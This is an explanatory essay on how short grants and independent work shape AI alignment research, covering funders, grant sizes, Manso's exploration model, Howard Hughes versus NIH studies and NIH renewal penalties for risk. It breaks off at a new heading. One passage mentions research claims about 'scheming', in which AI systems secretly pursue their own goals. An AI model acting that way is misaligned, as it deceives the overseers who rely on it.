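# How short grants and independent research shape AI alignment research

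## Short grants and independent researchers in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, even as the systems grow more capable than those people. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, describes a safe system as one whose internal representations people can understand, whose behaviour they can change in predictable ways, and whose dealings with humans and other AI systems turn out well for humanity. Researchers are some way from achieving these properties. Engineers often cannot follow a model's thinking except by reading the text it produces while it reasons, and newer models increasingly reason without producing any. Levine calls the current technique for steering a model from the inside "often brittle and unreliable".

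A good deal of AI alignment research happens outside companies and universities. Charitable funds have paid for much of this independent work through small grants to individuals, often for three to twelve months at a time. This arrangement could plausibly affect which problems people work on, whether anyone checks the results, and whether the results build on one another.

### Where the work happens

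Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models employ their own alignment researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research shifted away from universities and towards these companies and nonprofits. Computing power explains much of the shift. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the best systems. Those who do give up control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review.

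Universities give researchers more freedom but have far less computing power. The average stipend for a computer science doctorate is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, funded mostly by donors, try to combine a company's speed with an academic's freedom. Governments have also entered the field. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project, and two US agencies jointly fund university research through a programme called AI Forge.

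Researchers with no institution are hard to count. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) added up the staff of known organisations and separately estimated the number of independent researchers, partly from the number of people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A commenter objected that most of those people had employers, so the method counted them twice.

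### The terms

An invented example will serve for all the definitions: a method for detecting when a language model is lying.

A *grant horizon* is how long a researcher can count on being paid before having to win new money. Someone who starts work on the lie detector in January with a six-month grant has a horizon of three months by the beginning of April. A *stipend* is a grant that pays a person's living costs, such as rent and food, rather than a project's expenses, such as computing time. An *independent researcher* does research without an employer, usually on a stipend. One example is a physics graduate who builds the detector with money from a charitable fund and has no supervisor.

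A *research agenda* is a linked set of problems and methods that people pursue over several projects towards one goal. For example, an agenda could be to find out how models represent truth, use that to build a detector, and then extend the detector to models that hide their reasoning, which would probably take several years. *Exploration* means trying an approach of unknown value, as when a physicist drops a working detector to pursue an untested theory of deception. *Exploitation* means continuing with an approach known to work, such as spending the year improving the detector.

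*Replication* means repeating a study, with the same or new data and models, to see whether its result holds. For example, a second group might try the detector on a model its inventor never used. *Consolidation* means turning separate results into tested, citable knowledge and tools that others build on. For the detector, that might include a maintained software library and a paper comparing it with alternatives.

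### Who pays

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, gives the fullest public picture of funding. The table groups its figures by type of funder.

| Type of funder | Funders | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest foundation | Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| Other large donors and donor advisers | Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $105m, without Astralis | $440m |
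| Foundation attached to an AI company | OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Rounds in which outside evaluators advise several donors | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | $35m | $109m |
| Science foundation | Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Funds for individuals and new projects | BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | about $7m | $33m |

These figures cover AI safety, which is a wider category than alignment and includes policy work, security and training courses. Some money appears twice because one fund passes it to another, and many entries are guesses. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of individual grants, carries a similar warning about its totals for funders that do not report their donations.

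Funding has clearly risen. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168m to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and was on track for more than $1bn in 2026. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 is the sum of two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists.) Most of the growth comes from established funders. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time.

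The table omits several sources of funding, including AI companies' spending on their own alignment staff. The Alignment Project, whose backers include companies and foundations, has a pool of over £27m. AI Forge offers US universities one-year awards of about $1.5m. Companies also fund outside work through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5m, though the fund appears to be winding down.

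Manifund does not split its totals by recipient, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share that reaches individuals. A rough guess can be based on the four funds in the last row of the table, which expect to give about $33m in 2026, a little under 2% of the roughly $1.85bn total. Lightcone Commons also accepts individuals, and counting all of its money would raise the share to about 4%. The true share could be lower, because these funds also support organisations, or higher, because large foundations pay individuals indirectly through fellowships such as MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

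A small share of the money can still set the working conditions of many people, particularly at the start of their careers. BlueDot, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, had made 1,276 by 1 November, while Manifund counts 232 from Coefficient Giving in all of 2025. Most of BlueDot's grants were tiny. Its "rapid grants", which also cover events and travel, average about $3,000, and its grants to people moving into safety or biosecurity work average about $59,000.

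Conditions at established nonprofits are very different. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, received commitments of over $30m from several funders in 2025. Having several funders makes losing any single renewal less damaging. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch post for a public database of funding opportunities, describes much smaller projects that may need $30,000 to survive another quarter. In that initiative's first round, 33 of 581 applications received funding, averaging about $30,000 each.

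The security of even a long grant depends on the donor's wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If that is right, a crash in the value of AI companies could reduce how far ahead everyone in the field can plan.

### Short grants and independence are different things

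Researchers on short grants often have no employer, but either condition can occur without the other. A university team on an AI Forge award has one year of project money, but the professor normally still has a salary when the year ends. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start new safety organisations, offers career transition grants of up to $500,000, enough to keep one person working independently for years.

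Short grants and independent research usually go together for practical reasons. Six months of living costs for one person is a small sum, and large foundations are not set up to evaluate small sums. EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 to 2026. It says that a first cheque of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size. Newcomers also have little track record, so a short grant limits how much a funder can lose if it misjudges them. Paying a person can be legally harder than paying an organisation, and *Closing the LTFF* gives this as one reason the fund's managers stepped back.

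If researchers choose badly because their money is about to run out, funders should make longer grants. If the problem is that they work alone, with nobody to read a draft or maintain the code after they leave, a longer stipend would mostly give them more time alone, and a job or a mentor would help more. A simple comparison between stipend holders and company employees cannot show which problem is responsible, because the two groups differ in time horizon, colleagues, computing power and experience, and any of these could explain a difference in their work.

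### Three questions about short grants

Someone with six months of funding has a reason to pick a problem that will produce results within five. Short grants may therefore favor quick experiments over theory that needs two years of groundwork, even where the theory is worth more. They may also encourage exploration, because a fund can spread the same money over many more people if each grant is short, and it can stop funding whatever fails. EA Funds makes this case for the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It expects most grants to return little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest, and it keeps applications open to everyone in the hope of finding projects that no funder would have thought to request.

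How much exploration short grants support depends on who chooses the projects. Transformer reports that safety research is concentrated in a few areas. One example it gives is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called that surge "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. If he is right about the cause, even a large number of small grants may fund a narrow range of research when the grantmakers have similar preferences.

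A researcher who needs a new grant by the summer will want something new to show for the last one, and confirming another person's result rarely looks new. Reporting a failed replication may also hurt the researcher socially, since the person who published the original result could be a friend of the next grant evaluator. Yet replication suits a short grant unusually well because the task has a clear end, the method already exists, and a newcomer can learn the field by doing it.

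Alignment research needs outside checks. According to a paper quoted in Transformer, a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the striking claims about "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, and these authors may be prone to over-interpret what they see. Company research has a different bias. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar there was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. An outsider with three months and no stake in either camp could offer a useful check if the experiment runs on a model outsiders can access.

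When a stipend ends, its holder may take a job on another subject, leaving the results in a forum post and some code that nobody maintains. Formal publication is hard to fit into a short grant. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is half of a six-month grant. However, a forum post is free to read and can draw detailed criticism within days, so a good idea may reach people able to develop it sooner than it would through a paper. Small grants can also start organisations that later consolidate results. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that began with $143,000 in August 2023 and eventually merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation with a $160m grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose this example for a fundraising appeal, so it shows that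 such growth is possible but not how common it is among grantees.

Consolidation may also fail for reasons other than short grants. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing known methods. Transformer attributes this kind of problem to a closed community. It cites David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who found that safety researchers outside academia often gave the same few reasons for avoiding the usual machine learning venues, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Avoiding those venues would do as much harm among well-paid nonprofit staff as among people on stipends, and longer grants would not fix it.

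## Long, forgiving grants: Howard Hughes investigators compared with NIH grantees

The evidence people most often cite for longer grants comes from American biomedicine, where a small group of scientists hold unusually long and forgiving awards. All of it concerns established biologists rather than alignment researchers. The theory behind it is more general and needs only simple arithmetic.

### Why early failure has to be cheap

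In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how a funder or employer should pay someone to try an untested approach when a reliable one is available. He concludes that the funder should tolerate early failure and reward late success. Paying for results from the start and dropping whoever fails to deliver works well for getting people to repeat what they already know how to do, but it can stop them from trying anything else.

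In an invented example, a researcher can use a known method, which succeeds half the time, or a new one. The new method is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80% of the time, or useless, never succeeding. Each attempt takes one period, and the researcher wants as many successes as possible.

If the researcher has money for only one period, they should use the known method, because it has 0.5 expected successes and the new method has (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.4.

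With two guaranteed periods, the researcher can also learn from the first attempt. A useless method never succeeds, so one success proves that the new method is good and has an 80% chance of working again. After a failure, that chance drops to about 13%, and the researcher does better returning to the known method. Starting with the new method therefore yields 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 expected successes, slightly more than the 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 from using the known method twice.

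If the funder pays for the second period only after a success in the first, starting with the new method gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72, because the researcher can no longer recover from a failure. The known method gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, so it is again the better choice. Ending the funding after a failure lowers the total for both methods, but it lowers the new method's total more because the new method fails more often.

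The funder may still want the researcher to try the new method, because after a failure it can give the second period's money to somebody else, who uses the known method and succeeds half the time. The funder's total stays at 1.02 whoever does the work, but the first researcher's own total falls to 0.72. So a fund that quickly drops people who fail can look efficient by its own total and still give every grantee a reason to stick with the known method. Manso therefore emphasizes commitment, since the funder may do better by promising in advance to keep paying, even if it would later prefer to stop.

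To generalise the example, let *p* be the known method's chance of success, *m* the new method's chance on the first try, and *q* its chance after one success. With two guaranteed periods, Manso's condition for trying the new method simplifies to *m* ≥ *p* / (1 + *q* − *p*). Here the threshold is 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.385, and the new method's 0.4 is just above it. If a failure ends the funding, by the same reasoning the threshold is *p*(1 + *p*) / (1 + *q*), or about 0.417, and 0.4 is too low.

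A longer guarantee widens the margin because a researcher who finds a good method can use it for longer. But extra time does not help if the grant ties the researcher to one method. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) make this point in the appendix to *Incentives and Creativity*, their study of biologists. A researcher who must stay with the new method for both periods, even if it fails in the first, can expect only 0.8 successes and would propose the known method instead.

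| Funding terms | Known method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| One period | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| Two periods, the second only after a success | **0.75** | 0.72 |
| Two guaranteed periods, no switching | **1.00** | 0.80 |
| Two guaranteed periods, free to switch | 1.00 | **1.02** |
| Three guaranteed periods, free to switch | 1.50 | **1.64** |

In Manso's full model, the researcher can also choose to do no work, and the funder sees only results. The best contract for exploration then pays nothing for early success, which more often comes from the known method, and pays well for later success. In some cases it even pays for early failure, which can be better evidence that the researcher tried something new. Manso also proves that a series of short contracts can never fully match a long one for exploration, and sometimes cannot produce exploration however much they pay. For routine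 work, short contracts do just as well as long ones.

In this model, the threat of losing funding discourages idleness but also pushes people towards the known method. The threat helps if the main temptation is to do nothing, but does harm if the new approach takes much more effort than the known one.

### A laboratory test

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory on 379 people at a Harvard laboratory. Most of them ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the "previous manager" described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried to sell anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it required a very different recipe, so anyone who moved there was likely to earn less at first.

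Ederer and Manso assigned people at random to different pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the profits from rounds 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of the profits from all rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Profits from rounds 11–20, but the game stops after round 10 if early profits are low | 47% | 45% |
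| The same, with a payment to anyone whose game stops | 59% | 65% |

People on a fixed wage had nothing to lose by exploring, but they put in less effort. They spent about 24 seconds a round on their decisions, compared with about 30 for people who got a share of the profits, and fewer of them kept careful notes. People threatened with an early stop behaved much like people whose pay depended on profits from the first round. A payment on dismissal partly offset the effect of the threat, though the evidence for this is weaker. The last column leaves out people whose game stopped early, and when Ederer and Manso included them, the payment's effect on finding the best location was no longer statistically significant.

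The threat of an early stop discouraged exploration partly because Ederer and Manso set the required profit low enough to reach with the old manager's recipe, so exploring only added risk. They say their prediction depends crucially on this choice. If nobody could have reached the required profit with the old recipe, the threat would presumably have encouraged exploration.

A second experiment, with 30 people in Los Angeles, tested when an employer benefits from rewarding exploration. Players chose between a gold mine with known odds and one that might be rich or empty. When the uncertain mine had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 players tried it first if their pay depended only on gold from the second period, compared with 9 if gold from both periods counted. The employer also earned more by paying only for second-period gold. When the chance was 5%, the employer earned less that way, because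 players were unlikely to find a rich mine.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that pay terms affect whether people explore or play safe. But the players earned about $24 for an hour of the lemonade game, and their careers weren't at stake. It would take evidence from science to show whether scientists respond the same way.

### Two ways to fund a biologist

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest public funder of biomedical research in the US. Its most common grant for projects that scientists propose themselves is the R01. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, instead appoints scientists as "investigators" and funds their work while they stay at their own universities. In a 2011 paper in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, Azoulay and colleagues compared the two because the Hughes terms came close to what Manso's theory recommends.

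| | NIH R01 grant | Hughes investigator award |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three to five years | Usually five years at first |
| What it funds | A project with planned experiments | A person, who may change direction |
| First review | Like any other review | Lenient |
| After a failed renewal | Money stops | Two-year wind-down |
| Feedback | Written comments of uneven depth | Questions from eminent scientists, and annual meetings with other investigators |

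Azoulay and colleagues checked that Hughes was lenient at first. About 15% of investigators lost the award at their first review, and 28% of the rest lost it at their second. An extra paper in the top 1% by citations raised the chance of passing the second review by about five percentage points, but had no measurable effect on the chance of passing the first. Investigators published 29 papers on average in their first five years, but reviewers saw only five from each, so investigators had little reason to publish papers just to increase their total.

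The difference in length between a single Hughes award and a single NIH grant is smaller than it looks. According to Nintil, José Luis Ricón's blog on science and its funding, fewer than 10% of the NIH's R01 grants now run for three years or less, and five years is normal. The grant horizon differs more. Most Hughes investigators win renewal, which is a further grant to the same person or project that depends on results so far, and Nintil puts their median time on the award at 16 years. An R01 can also run for decades, but its holder has to compete again at each renewal and gets no wind-down funding after losing.

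In 1980 Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, and later wrote that without strong data in time, his NIH funding "would have come to an abrupt end". The project worked within four years, and he shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007. The case supports Manso's theory about the pressure to play safe, but it shows that a project grant leaves a determined scientist some freedom. Azoulay and colleagues wanted to know how many other scientists had followed such advice.

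### How the investigators' work changed

Azoulay and colleagues began with 73 investigators whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995, and a comparison group of 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were one-time grants worth about a third of a typical R01, so the winners still depended on the NIH. The researchers then removed people with no reasonable counterpart in the other group: four investigators with exceptional records and 45 prize winners whom Hughes would have been very unlikely to appoint. That left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

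They next estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from gender, training, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. Prize winners with a higher estimated chance counted for more, so someone with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance. They then compared how each scientist's output changed between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006. Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as talent that affects output equally in both periods.

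The table shows, as a percentage, how much more the Howard Hughes investigators produced than the NIH grantees. It starts with a direct comparison of the two groups' output, followed by a comparison of changes in output, and then a weighted version of that second comparison, which Azoulay and colleagues prefer.

| Papers | Plain comparison | Changes over time | Weighted changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
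| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 25% by citations | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| Top 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

On the preferred method, a Hughes award nearly doubled the number of papers in the top 1%. The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 215% for the increase.

The two groups had similar output for about three years after the appointments and diverged only after four or five. A funder who evaluated the programme after three years would have seen no benefit. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed eight of the investigators. Some had started new projects straight away, while others had waited for their first renewal before branching out.

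Exploration should also produce more failures. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "flop" if it ranked below the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment, and found about 35% more flops among Hughes investigators than among NIH grantees. They regard this as evidence against the idea that Hughes simply picked winners. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because investigators also published about a quarter more papers overall on a similar weighted comparison, so flops made up only a slightly larger share of their work. A flop could also be a respectable paper. One investigator's three flops ranked in the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles by citations. Counting papers in the bottom quarter of the whole field applies the same standard to everyone, and on that measure the difference between the groups was too uncertain to count as evidence.

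To measure changes of topic, Azoulay and colleagues used the subject keywords that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. On average, about 8.5% of an investigator's later keywords had already appeared in that person's earlier work, compared with 10.4% for prize winners. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated overlap was about 10% lower for investigators. A wider range of journals cited investigators' papers. Their topics were also slightly newer, though the difference was significant at the 5% level under only two of the five estimation methods. These results suggest that investigators explored more, but the shift is small compared with the gain in top papers, and most scientists in both groups changed topics a good deal.

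### Did the award cause the difference?

Funders and researchers still use these results to argue for longer awards. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, an article on science philanthropy, cites work comparing Hughes investigators with "similarly accomplished" NIH grantees. The main dispute is whether the two groups were similarly accomplished. Hughes investigators could have done better because of the award (a treatment effect) or because Hughes chose people who would have done better anyway (a selection effect).

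Before appointment, the average investigator already had 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the average prize winner. Nintil argues that no statistical adjustment can easily correct for such a gap. By the end of the study, the most successful investigator had 144 top-1% papers and the most successful prize winner had 38, even though prize winners outnumbered investigators by more than five to one.

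The weighting works only if the records contain everything that influenced Hughes's choices. The jury also assessed each finalist's credentials and future plans in depth, and the best statistical model of its choices had a fit of only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nintil compares the problem to picking fund managers. Some managers with five good years are skilled and others were lucky, and only the skilled ones continue to do well. The weighting likewise favours prize winners who had a run of successful papers before the mid-1990s. If Hughes's jury could tell skill from luck and the model could not, the comparison group's performance would later decline for reasons unrelated to funding. The weighted prize winners' output of highly cited papers did decline, and Azoulay and colleagues do not explain why.

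They give two reasons to doubt that selection explains the difference. Universities nominated candidates, so adventurous scientists could not apply on their own. The two groups' earlier work was also about equally novel and drew citations from a similar range of journals, which makes it less likely that Hughes had picked people who were about to change direction. But they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the jury was good at spotting such people. Nintil points out that universities that knew what Hughes liked could also have chosen their nominees accordingly.

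The estimate also depends on the method. The simpler comparison of changes gives 44% for the top 1% of papers, less than half the preferred figure. Azoulay and colleagues have good reason to prefer weighting, because investigators were already on the rise before their appointment and the simpler method assumes that both groups were following the same trend. But the weights come from a model that explains little of how Hughes chose investigators.

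The gap was also smaller with a second comparison group. MIT News reported that the first version of the working paper included 92 scientists with the NIH's MERIT awards for highly promising projects. In that version, Howard Hughes investigators had about as many papers in the top 5% as the MERIT scientists and 50% more in the top 1%, but three times as many in the top 1% as the prize winners. The gap with the MERIT group may have been smaller because its members were a better match in ability, or because they had better funding terms than ordinary NIH grantees.

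The grants themselves seem likely to have had some effect, given the theory and the laboratory results, but 97% is probably too high an estimate. Adjusting for the few characteristics in the records reduced the unadjusted gap from 162% to 97%, and adjusting for what the jury learned about each person would probably reduce it further. Azoulay told MIT News that the study was a first look at the topic and did not settle it.

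### Time, money, freedom or feedback

Even if the Hughes program caused the whole difference in results, that would not show that long grants work, because its investigators received several advantages at once. The average NIH R01 grant paid $225,000 a year in direct costs in 2007, while Nintil puts Hughes support at about $1m a year. According to UMass Amherst (2024), new investigators receive roughly $11m over seven years, and their support can be renewed indefinitely. Azoulay and colleagues concede that Hughes investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. They add that papers per dollar would be a poor measure of productivity if truly creative ideas are scarce regardless of funding.

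Prestige could also raise citations without improving the research. Azoulay and colleagues later tested this on papers that investigators had published just before their appointment, which the award could not have improved. Bob Grant reports in *The HHMI Bump* that these papers received 12% more citations than expected. A rise of that size would lift some papers into the top 1%, so prestige probably explains part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a doubling. Hughes laboratories may also have attracted better students. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90.

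The NIH's Pioneer Award, which also funds people instead of projects but for at most five years, gives some indication of how much the extra years matter. Nintil describes an evaluation in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by 35 Pioneers and several comparison groups, including Hughes investigators. The investigators scored only slightly higher than the Pioneers, and both scored higher than Pioneer finalists and matched R01 holders. If selection were equally good in both programmes, this would suggest that most of the benefit comes within five years. But Pioneers were expensive, and the same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most simulated cases, more citations in total.

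The evaluators also found that about 80% of unsuccessful Pioneer applicants pursued their proposed research at least in part, using other grants or no funding, and 24% pursued it completely. Established scientists often have other ways to pay for a risky idea, which limits the effect any one award can have.

In Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, Ricón separates the length of funding from the freedom it gives. A funder could support a person to do anything for one year, or support a single project for 20 years. Ricón knows of no long project that reviewers could not have assessed along the way, and he suggests that shorter grants with sensible milestones could work as well as one long grant. He thinks Manso's model leaves this out because its funder judges only successes and failures, whereas a knowledgeable reviewer can look at a year of failed attempts and see whether they were the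 right ones to make.

His argument depends on reviewers who know the whole plan. Ricón gives the example of a biologist who needs five years to build a cheaper measuring tool and five more to make a discovery with it. A panel that sees only the tool may be unimpressed and refuse the second grant, so the biologist chooses a lesser project that fits into five years. He would have one panel approve the full plan at the start and guarantee the second stage if the tool works. Hughes itself moved from five-year to seven-year terms, and the only reason Ricón could find was that opening up new areas of research is very difficult. (A survey experiment with US professors, which varies the length and size of hypothetical grants separately, offers more direct evidence on the value of time.)

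### From a Hughes laboratory to a six-month stipend

The "short" grants in this comparison lasted three to five years, six to ten times as long as a six-month stipend, and their holders had university posts. The results therefore compare fairly long horizons with very long ones. An independent researcher has no such post and loses the money for rent when a grant runs out, so the pressure to play safe could well be stronger. But we can't use the 97% figure, or any other number from the Hughes data, to estimate how much a longer stipend would improve that person's work.

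Manso's arithmetic carries over more easily because it depends on how many attempts a grant allows. A researcher who can test in three weeks whether a lie detector works on a second language model has time for eight such attempts on a six-month grant. That is enough to try a strange idea, drop it and return to a safer one before applying for renewal. If a theory needs two years of groundwork, the same grant covers only a quarter of that time. Short grants should therefore deter slow theoretical work far more than unusual experiments.

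The effect also depends on what grantmakers reward at renewal. If they look for a neat positive result on a popular topic, researchers can meet that standard with familiar methods, just as the lemonade sellers could meet theirs with the old recipe. Grantmakers could instead renew people who tried something informative and can explain why it failed. That requires legibility, meaning that an outside evaluator can easily see whether a plan or result is good. This is difficult for a small fund in a young field, where experts disagree about which failures are informative.

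Hughes could be lenient because it chose people who already had a major success independent of their mentors. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less exceptional scientists. A fund that supports newcomers has no such record to judge them by, and it uses the first six months partly to learn who is good. Some people will do little with the money, and in Manso's model the threat of losing it can help in such cases. A fund could protect itself against bad choices by offering a short first grant and a long second one, but newcomers would then have a reason to pick a safe first project.

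A formal model also supports spreading money over many short grants. In this 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which Nintil cites, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. The model assumes that the funder's policy doesn't affect which projects researchers propose. Nintil argues, however, that researchers propose bold work only when they expect enough time to finish it. If so, the funder will be choosing among safer projects than it realises.

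A fund could copy some of the Hughes terms at little cost. Letting grantees change projects without asking takes no extra money, and in the worked example it determines whether a grantee explores or chooses safe work. A fund could also keep paying grantees after refusing a renewal. Hughes does this for two years after a five-year award, which would correspond to a little over two months after a six-month stipend.

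Good feedback would be much harder to supply. Hughes relied on eminent scientists' time to provide it, and Azoulay and colleagues suspect the feedback would get worse if the programme grew a great deal. A newcomer with no supervisor probably needs feedback more than a Hughes investigator does.

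## What happens at renewal: risk and funding gaps at the NIH

Someone on a six-month grant has to win the next one almost immediately, so a short grant affects research mainly through its renewal. In Manso's model, people avoid untested methods if an early failure would end their funding. Real reviewers could be more or less forgiving than that. Even a successful renewal can cause trouble if the money arrives late and the people it pays cannot wait. Two large studies of the NIH's R01 grants each examine one of these problems.

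### How renewal depends on risk

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 NIH grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. A cycle begins when the NIH funds a proposal and ends when the money runs out or the NIH renews the grant, usually three to five years later. Of these cycles, 45% ended in renewal. The rate was 40% for first cycles and just over half for grants already renewed at least once.

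Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see the renewal proposals, so they judged each grant's riskiness from the papers it had produced, using four measures.

*Extreme tail outcomes* is the spread between the citation ranks of a grant's best and worst papers. The spread is 80 points if they rank at the 95th and 15th percentiles, and 10 if they rank at the 60th and 50th. Riskier research should more often produce both hits and failures, so its spread should tend to be wider.

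A paper's *disruption* score depends on what later papers cite. Suppose a paper on the cause of stomach ulcers cites ten older papers on stomach acid. It scores highly if later papers cite it without citing those ten, but not if they cite the older papers too. Each grant gets the rank of its most disruptive paper.

*Pivoting* is the share of keyword pairs in the grant's papers that the scientist had not used in the previous five years. A heart specialist who starts publishing on gut bacteria would score highly, even if hundreds of others already study them.

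*Standing out* is the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that appear in no other proposal that the same NIH institute funded through the same review panel that year. Someone who studies memory in octopuses while everyone else uses mice would score highly, even after 20 years of work on octopuses.

For each measure, Azoulay and Greenblatt compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth. They adjusted for the scientist's age, training, citations and earlier funding, the university's funding, the grant's length and year, and the panel. The last two columns of the table combine several of their estimates.

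| Measure | Gap in renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest | Gap after also adjusting for the number and quality of papers | How much steeper the penalty is for new investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | 9.5 points | 4.3 points | 32% |
| Disruption | 11.1 points | 4.6 points | 15% |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points | 9.2 points | 25% |
| Standing out | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 80% |

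The NIH renewed riskier grants less often on every measure, but neither column clearly shows the right size of the gap. Without the adjustment for papers, a grant can look risky because its holder is a weaker researcher. For example, a narrow spread of citations can mean that every paper did well, and reviewers would want to renew such a grant whatever its risk. But the adjustment hides part of the penalty for risk if risky work leads to fewer or weaker papers, as it may, and reviewers refuse to renew it for that reason.

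Most of the disruption gap comes from the least disruptive grants. Grants whose papers were all in the least disruptive tenth had a renewal rate 8.9 points higher than those in the middle, while the rate for the most disruptive was only 2.2 points lower, and no lower after the adjustment for papers. Pivoting is the measure closest to exploration, and the only one of the four whose gap grows after the adjustment. Scientists who changed direction lost renewals more often than others with similar papers.

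A "new investigator" here means someone in the first cycle of a first R01, who may have finished a doctorate ten or more years ago. The extra penalty for this group is clearest for standing out and for extreme tail outcomes. The evidence is weak for disruption, and the difference in pivoting fades after the adjustment for papers. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences seemed to face a smaller penalty on some measures, but there are too few of them for precise estimates. If the pattern carries over to alignment, it would matter a good deal, because most people on a first stipend have a much shorter record than any R01 holder.

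These figures come from the paper's February 2025 version. Azoulay and Greenblatt have since revised the abstract. It still reports lower renewal rates on all four measures and a sharper penalty for new investigators, but gives no new numbers. They now define risk as a scientist's choice, made in advance, to work on something with a wider or less well understood range of outcomes than the alternatives. The February measures capture that choice only indirectly, because they rely on how the work turned out.

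### Why novelty and risk come apart

Researchers who study funding often treat novelty as a stand-in for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately, as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared in any biomedical paper within the previous three years. It had almost no correlation with extreme tail outcomes or disruption, and only a modest one (0.32) with pivoting. The NIH renewed novel grants more often than others, and the reward for novelty was about as large as the penalty for risk.

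Whether a project is new to the world is a separate question from whether it might fail. A biologist who applies a new imaging tool to the protein they have always studied is doing novel but fairly safe work. A heart specialist who moves to gut bacteria is taking a risk, even though that field may be decades old. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the real example of the proposal that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which contradicted medical opinion but was fairly easy to test. They suggest that funders have a mandate to support new ideas but may prefer safe ones.

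The penalty for pivoting was over 50% larger among grants with above-average novelty than among other grants.

An alignment fund could make the same mistake. New language models appear every few months, so a grantee can produce something new with little risk by running a familiar test on the latest one. A grantmaker who renews that grantee's funding but turns down someone whose theory failed may believe the fund rewards adventurous work.

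### How much of the penalty is deserved

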